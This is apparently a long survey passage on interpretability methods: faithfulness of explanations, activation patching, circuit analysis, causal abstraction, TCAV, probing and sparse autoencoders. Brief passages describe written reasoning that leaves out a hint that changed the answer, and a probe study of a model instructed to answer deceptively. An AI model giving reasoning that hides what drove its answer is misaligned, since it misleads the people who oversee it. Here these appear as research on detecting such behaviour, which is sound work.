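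Researchers still use attention this way, though often with more care. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation, then checks it by removing the sentences with the most attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was very likely to use the word, attention to it averaged 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it complied. The paper warns that attention shows where information is routed but doesn't directly show what the model uses.

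### Faithful or merely convincing

Two years before Wiegreffe and Pinter, Herman (2017) drew the distinction they ended with. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* separated *descriptive* explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Herman warned that tests with people can reward persuasion. People more readily understand and trust an explanation that fits what they already believe. If those beliefs are false, then beyond some point a less faithful explanation will score higher.

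Herman expected the problem to grow, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score best, and proposed building explanations in two steps. A researcher might first fit a decision tree with 40 levels and measure how well it matches the model, then cut it to ten levels for human readers. Anyone could then see how much accuracy was lost in the simplification.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished more sharply between *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case in court, where a judge might take it as the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

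Jacovi and Goldberg argued that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also argued that tests should not use the correct answers to the task, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Das and colleagues' comparison of networks' attention with human attention would fail the first requirement.

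Jacovi and Goldberg also rejected users' performance as evidence of faithfulness, and imagined a system to show why. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users perform better because they learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation. The system would pass Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded tests because it is useful, even though every explanation it gives is false. Forward simulation is a better check here, because the highlighted words do little to help users predict the model's output.

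Most tests of faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg found, relied on one of three assumptions:

| Assumption | When an explanation fails |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | It differs between two models with the same predictions, or leads to different predictions from the model's |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | It differs between similar inputs with similar outputs |
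| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Deleting the parts it marks as important doesn't change the prediction |

Jain and Wallace's argument uses the second assumption, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the first.

Jacovi and Goldberg described these assumptions without endorsing them, and each has clear exceptions. Two programs can sort any list correctly by different methods. The two-unit loan network gives nearly the same score to two borrowers on either side of a debt of 1.5, even though debt affects their scores differently. In "This is not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on "not". A method that fails one of these tests may therefore still describe the model correctly.

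Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to keep proving that methods are unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must be wrong about some input, and a determined critic will find one. Rudin had used much the same premise to argue for readable models. They replied that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing, and that people had made the same claim about attention. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. They left it to other researchers to work out how to measure it.

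### Activation patching

Mechanistic researchers measure it by intervening inside the network. In *activation patching*, they transfer an activation from one run of a model to another and see what happens to the output. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a *clean* input and record the output.
2. Run it on a *corrupted* input, which is similar but should produce a different output, and save the activations.
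3. Run the clean input again, but replace the activation of one component with the saved one, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
4. Compare the new output with the first. A large change means that the component carries information that affects the answer.

The loan network is small enough to do this by hand. The first borrower, with an income of 6 and a debt of 2, produces activations of 2 and 1 and a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A second borrower, with an income of 10 and a debt of 1, produces activations of 8 and 0 and a score of 8. Moving only the second borrower's first activation into the first borrower's run gives a score of 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Moving only the second activation gives 2 − 0 = 2. So the first unit accounts for 6 points of the 7.5-point difference between the borrowers, and the second for 1.5. In larger networks, the separate effects rarely sum to the total difference.

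Patching can show where in the network a word matters, whereas deleting the word, as leave-one-out scores do, shows only that it matters. Patching also avoids the main weakness of Jain and Wallace's search, because the trained model produces the replacement activation itself, though the combination of that activation with the rest of the run may still be unusual.

### A circuit for finding the right name

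*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a version of patching to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it calculates probabilities. The researchers measured the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

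The model has 144 separate attention mechanisms, called heads. The researchers worked backward from the output, patching each head along one route at a time to find which heads influenced the answer, then which heads influenced those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. In outline, some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". The last group, the *name movers*, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

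Wang and colleagues used attention weights as clues for this account. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, which suggested that they were copying it. To test this separately, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the heads that suppress "John", the name movers' attention shifted towards "John". These tests largely answer Jain and Wallace, whom the researchers cited as a reason to test explanations more strictly.

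### Faithfulness as a number

To test a circuit, researchers *ablate* the rest of the model, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the task. They can then calculate

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated baseline) ÷ (full model − ablated baseline)

Each term is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and the baseline is the performance left when everything is ablated. Suppose the circuit alone gives a logit difference of 2.6, the baseline is 0 and the full model gives 3.0. The score is 2.6 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.87. If the baseline were 1.0, the score would fall to (2.6 − 1.0) ÷ (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.80.

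Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages over sentences containing three different names, such as one in which a third person does the giving. These averages preserve the grammar but don't show which name is repeated. The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance, with a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56.

"Faithfulness" here is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's output, which a surrogate can also do. A circuit has the advantage of using the model's own parts, but it can omit some that the model relies on. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

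They therefore added two more criteria. *Completeness* requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same parts. If C is the circuit, M the model, K any set of heads in the circuit and F the average logit difference, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. A circuit that left out the backups would fail, because removing the name movers would ruin the circuit and barely affect the model. *Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some of the others are gone.

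The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original size. It also did well on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the worst set to remove, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, which means the circuit is missing something substantial.

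A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads, shows why the extra criteria are needed. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by the first measure it was more faithful than the larger circuit. But removing a group of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the right name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the result is independent evidence that the model relies on detecting the repeated name.

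### Scores that depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the 87% figure depends on the ablation method. Researchers can replace an activation with zero, an average, noise or a value from another input. They can ablate a whole component or only its connection to one other component, at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices.

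They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. Using activations from single corrupted sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every word position. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the typical score to well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was a problem because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections between heads at particular words, so ablating connections at those positions was the closest test of their claim.

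A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose that on one sentence the full model's logit difference is 5.0 and the circuit's is 4.0, and on another they are 0.1 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.55, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (80% + 1,000%) ÷ 2 = 540%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is more sensible, but large errors in opposite directions can then cancel out, so a circuit can match the model on average and still misrepresent it on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

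Some of this variation arises because the ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros also deletes the information that the next word should be a name, so to pass, a circuit must include the mechanism that supplies it. Replacing them with averages keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers can't define the best circuit for a task without also specifying the ablation and the measure. This is a more technical version of Lipton's demand for a stated objective. It helps explain why zeros and averages give different results, but it is a weaker explanation for a median above 100%, which is a reason to doubt the circuit.

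### Causal abstraction

A circuit identifies the parts involved, but researchers usually also want to say what those parts compute. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher matches each step of the algorithm to some part of the network, changes both in the same way, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task with four objects, arranged as a left pair and a right pair. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two results.

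Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". Now replace the result for the left pair with the one from another input, where the left pair doesn't match. The algorithm then compares "no match" with "no match" and answers "yes". If the network contains the same step, copying the corresponding activations from the second input into the first should change its answer to "yes". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

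The corresponding activations are hard to find because a step may not be stored in a few separate units. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map* that converts the activations into new quantities, swap some of those, and convert everything back. The map is usually linear, which amounts to assuming that the network stores information along directions in its activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

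Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, and under assumptions they considered reasonable, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any output, each layer has some activations that produce it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply activations that make the network give that answer. The agreement therefore comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network normally operates.

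The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that couldn't do the task. On the four-object task, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained, random network. On the names task, it reached 100% with random versions of Pythia language models. One Pythia model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. For one algorithm on the four-object task, accuracy stayed at around 50%, which the researchers attributed to a map that was still too simple.

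Linear maps gave more plausible results. With the Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, although it sometimes exceeded the model's own. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but admitted they couldn't justify that formally. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the worst overfitting, but may miss information that a network stores in some other way.

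A more practical safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible map failed. A real mechanism for finding the indirect object should work for new names, so this failure is good evidence that the map had memorised its examples. It seems reasonable to require both this check and a comparison with a random network before accepting that a network carries out an algorithm, though more than one circuit or algorithm may still pass.

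### Written reasoning

Language models can also explain their answers in words, by writing out their reasoning first. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted that explanations from a text generator trained on human explanations tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Reasoning written before an answer is a somewhat different case, because it becomes part of the model's input and so can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by altering a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer never changes, the model probably reached it some other way. Researchers can also alter the question. Suppose a model answers C when a note says that a professor favours C, but answers B without the note. If the written reasoning supports C on other grounds and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer, however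 sound it looks.

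## Testing a model for concepts people already have: TCAV

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to its reader. Saliency maps highlight pixels and circuits consist of attention heads, but a doctor looking at a scan thinks about aneurysms. Some researchers therefore argued that explanations should use concepts their readers already have.

In *Meaningful Models*, a paper from the New York workshop, Condry (2016) used the psychology of concepts to argue that a model's output should use terms its audience knows. Condry described a concept as a symbol paired with a set of features. The word "dog", for example, goes with fur, two ears, four legs and a tail. On this account, a word means something only to people who have already linked it to such features. Condry's advice was mostly about design: state what a model is for, use few inputs, fit the model into people's existing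 work, and build an interface that translates its output for non-experts. The paper reported no experiments. Condry thought it difficult to make a model interpretable after training.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The method measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a trained network's predictions. They presented it at ICML's main conference in 2018.

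### How TCAV works

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The method has five steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*.
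4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activations move in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the result is positive.

The quantity in the fourth step is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations on photograph x, h is the zebra score as a function of those activations, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. S(x) is a single number for the whole concept, whereas a saliency map uses the gradient for each pixel.

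The two-unit loan network from earlier can illustrate the calculation. Its score is the first activation minus 1.5 times the second, so the gradient is (1, −1.5). Suppose a classifier trained on examples of "financially stretched" borrowers gives the vector (−0.6, 0.8). Then S = −0.6 − 1.2 = −1.8, and moving the activations by 0.1 in that direction lowers the score by 0.18. S is the same for every borrower because the score is a weighted sum of the two activations. In a deep network, more layers follow the activations, so S can be positive for some photographs and negative for others.

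If a user has 100 zebra photographs and S is positive for 80 of them, the TCAV score is 0.8. That score means little by itself, because random sets of photographs also produce vectors, and one might score 0.9 and another 0.15. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The stripes concept passes if its scores stay close to 0.8, while a meaningless concept should fail because its scores are scattered on both sides of 0.5.

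A concept can pass the test without being important. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of just 0.52 passes easily. The score also ignores the size of each effect, so 80 tiny increases and 20 large decreases still give 0.8. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

### Zebras, captions and eye scans

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others suggested bias. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. Thirty pictures of each concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested.

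These results are plausible, but nobody knew independently how the networks worked, so the researchers built a case in which they could find out. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a word written on each picture. For one network, the word always named the object. For the others, some or all of the captions were replaced with random words. A network could learn to use the object, the caption, or both. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the object.

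All four networks relied more on the object than on the caption for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this. The networks differed on cucumbers, where accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. The check is approximate because a network that does well without captions might still use them when they are present.

The researchers then showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against using those maps to judge which one matters more to a network. But none of the workers saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would understand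 TCAV better.

The last test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it also gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fitted a known fault, since the model often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. This is close to what Condry wanted, because an expert could criticise the model in medical terms. But it was one doctor's opinion, and the researchers didn't report correcting the model.

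### Concepts in single units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, also started from human concepts, but looked for them in individual units. They assembled a set of images labelled with over a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared those places with the pixels labelled for each concept:

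overlap = pixels in both ÷ pixels in either

If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both groups, the overlap is 400 ÷ 3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted any unit with an overlap above 0.04 as a detector, a lenient threshold. Even so, among units that people could interpret in the last layer tested, online workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people.

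Bau and colleagues also compared individual units with random mixtures of them. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it before the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged. But the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the original units matched human concepts far better than the random mixtures did.

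The rotation wouldn't change TCAV's results, because the concept vector and the gradient would rotate together. The rotated network is much less interpretable by Bau and colleagues' measure but exactly as interpretable as before by TCAV's, so agreeing to use human concepts doesn't settle what "interpretable" means.

### The user's questions and the user's examples

With TCAV, users learn only about the concepts they think to test. A hospital that tested its pneumonia model for "elderly" and "smoker" would not discover the problem with asthma. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that their method has a similar limit, because a unit that responds to a concept missing from their images gets a low score.

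*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), co-written by TCAV's first author, Been Kim, argues that machines' concepts differ from people's, so researchers need new words for machines' concepts. Familiar words also encourage confirmation bias. If researchers call a unit the "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, even though it may differ in systematic ways.

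As a first attempt, they taught a language model new words by training only the list of numbers that represents each word, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training used examples of preferred and rejected responses. One new word let users control the length of responses. Another stood for the model's own standard for a good response, and prompts containing it helped the researchers see what that standard was. Their proposal keeps Condry's aim of a shared vocabulary but drops the assumption that people already have it. Other researchers look for a network's concepts without choosing any in advance, often with sparse autoencoders.

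The user's choice of examples also affects the concept vectors. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues calculated each concept's vector twice for the same scene-recognition network, using examples from a different image collection each time. They compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The average across 32 concepts was only about 0.08, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Yet the vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. The researchers suspected that differences between the collections caused the low similarity. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

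TCAV's 500 training runs all use the same examples of the concept, so they don't test whether other examples would change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than the final TCAV scores, though, and different vectors could still produce similar scores. Repeating the whole test with examples from another source is a sensible precaution. So is trying more than one layer, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that a concept's vectors in different layers can lead to conflicting conclusions.

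Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether familiar concepts help people predict a model's output. In a study with 125 online participants, people given explanations with eight concepts predicted correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people shown example images instead. Individual results varied so much that the researchers saw little or no advantage in using concepts. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when there were eight to consider, but only 57% when there were 32.

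### Did the probe do the work?

The classifier in TCAV's third step is a probe, like the ones Méloux and colleagues trained on BERT. High accuracy may mean that the activations contain the property in a usable form, but a powerful probe might also achieve it by learning the task on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish the two. In a *control task*, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always be an adverb and "run" always a preposition. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The researchers then calculated

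selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, using 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three were about equally accurate on the real task, but the largest was also very good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

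*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, as control tasks assume. One of its probes scored 74% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper had ranked it as the most selective. The activations identify the words, which also helps a probe with the control task. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution rather than proof that a probe has learned the task by itself.

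A good control task also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

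### Decodable but not used

A selective probe shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that someone can extract it from the activations, but the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Guessing the tense of a new sentence would be right 50% of the time. A probe on one of these networks was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

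Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with. When the researchers trained the same type of network from random word representations, the probe's accuracy was only 61%. A network can therefore contain information from its starting representations whether or not its current task requires it.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by deleting the direction a probe has found for it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in small transformers trained on sequences such as "([{}])". Probes could decode the depth, the number of brackets still open. On the harder versions of the task, deleting the depth direction didn't reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by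 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about one. The researchers concluded that the models didn't need the decoded depth signal.

But deleting a direction may not delete the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives a simple example of a network that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads only the first copy and a researcher deletes that copy, the probe fails, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read the second. When Jiang deleted the directions that probes had found in real networks and trained new probes, the new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

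Jiang then kept deleting directions until linear probes could no longer find the property. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% on Jiang's relative measure, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The models depended heavily on properties that had looked unused after a single deletion.

Jiang's result doesn't directly contradict Sharma and colleagues'. Jiang's models had to output the quantity the probes read, so it isn't surprising that they needed it, whereas Sharma and colleagues' models had to predict brackets. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the depth information helps to direct attention. It seems unwise to call a property unused without training a new probe after each deletion, which takes little compute.

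TCAV avoids part of this problem because the directional derivative also depends on how the rest of the network responds to the concept's direction. An experiment on lying suggests why that helps. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's features twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

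When the researchers deleted 54 features that ranked high on both lists, 27% of the answers changed. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. When they calculated the rankings on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. So a probe can be accurate while relying partly on features that have little effect on the model's answers. TCAV's use of the gradient is a sensible response, although a gradient predicts only the effect of a very small change.

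### Probes in language models

Researchers who study language models often use TCAV's first step, finding a direction for a concept, without its second, calculating how that direction affects the model's output. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) automates the first step with an AI agent. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in a chosen concept, such as gender, and subtracts one side's average activation from the other's to get a direction. It then scores new activations by how far they point along that direction. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses linear probes to follow how chosen concepts become stronger or weaker as a model reads more text. Neither procedure includes the second step, so the scores are evidence that a concept is decodable, but not that the model uses it.

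But these simple methods have done better than unsupervised ones at detecting a known concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that used an autoencoder's features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured it on separate test data. The autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

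Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance by being in another language. They found no consistent improvement in any of these conditions. One likely reason is that an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so a probe on its features has less information. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a newer design improved only marginally on earlier autoencoders on the same 113 tasks.

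In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes took little compute and worked very well on prompts unlike the training data, while the autoencoders did worse. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Simple methods also beat autoencoders at steering a model's output in the AxBench benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed that gap by using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's features.

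Discussing the DeepMind results, Sam Marks argued that a probe used only as a classifier isn't an interpretability method. A company that wants to block harmful prompts needs accurate warnings and may not care what the probe's direction means. Marks also thought ordinary probes might match an autoencoder's performance even if the autoencoder had separated the model's concepts perfectly. A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so performing worse than a simple probe on that task still counts against autoencoders.

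## Recovering the model's own concepts: sparse autoencoders and chess

TCAV and other probes can find only the concepts that someone has thought to test. A network that reads medical scans, for example, might rely on a texture that no textbook mentions. Other researchers first look for the units a network computes with, whether or not people have words for them, and then try to understand those units.

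A model's concepts often don't correspond to individual neurons, the obvious place to look for them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition

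Many researchers came to explain such neurons by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in its activations, one for each feature.

For example, with two activations, three features, A, B and C, can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. We read a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. Multiplying and adding the numbers in two different directions the same way gives their overlap, −0.5.

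| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero recovers all three values exactly. When A and B are both active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If the features are independent, two or more coincide 0.7% of the time when each is active 5% of the time, and half the time when each is active half the time.

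In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only two features when the features were often active, but stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon, when the features were rarely active.

Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. The first activation in the table is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so someone who studied that unit alone would see it change for three unrelated reasons.

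### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the activations a into a much longer list f, with one number for each learned feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the b terms are fixed offsets. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

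The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours using few features at a time, and λ sets its strength. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values of f smaller. Later designs often replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

Nobody chooses the features in advance, so the method can in principle find one that has no name. But the penalty can also produce features that the network doesn't have. Suppose A and B are both active in the example above. An autoencoder with the right three directions can rebuild the activations exactly by setting A and B to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), can rebuild them with that feature alone, for a penalty of λ. If A and B occur together often enough, training will favour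 a separate feature for the pair, even though the network has only three.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, mostly using an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Some features responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences or legal text. A rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 on how well each fitted an explanation, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

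In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and errors in code.

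These results persuaded many people that autoencoders could show what a large model represents, and the bridge experiment confirmed that at least one feature affected the output as its name implied. But the list of features was far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

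### Different dictionaries, different units

The 2023 experiments had already shown that a larger autoencoder can split one feature of a smaller one into several, which Anthropic called *feature splitting*. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger one had three: one that responded to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. If autoencoders recover the model's own units, a larger one should instead find the same features as a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed.

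Splitting might just mean that the larger dictionary is more detailed. *Feature absorption* is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. One responded to words starting with S but not to "short", because another feature, specific to "short", also carried the information about its first letter. Using one feature instead of two reduces the sparsity penalty. Someone who read the first feature as "starts with S" would be wrong about "short".

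Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the general claim that sparse autoencoders find canonical units, which would have to be unique, complete and indivisible. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 small and moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had missed something. Others were versions of features the smaller autoencoder already had, and could replace them.

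To test whether the larger dictionaries contained indivisible units, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. It split many of them into meaningful parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The fourth direction in the example above would look like this to a researcher who didn't know about A and B.

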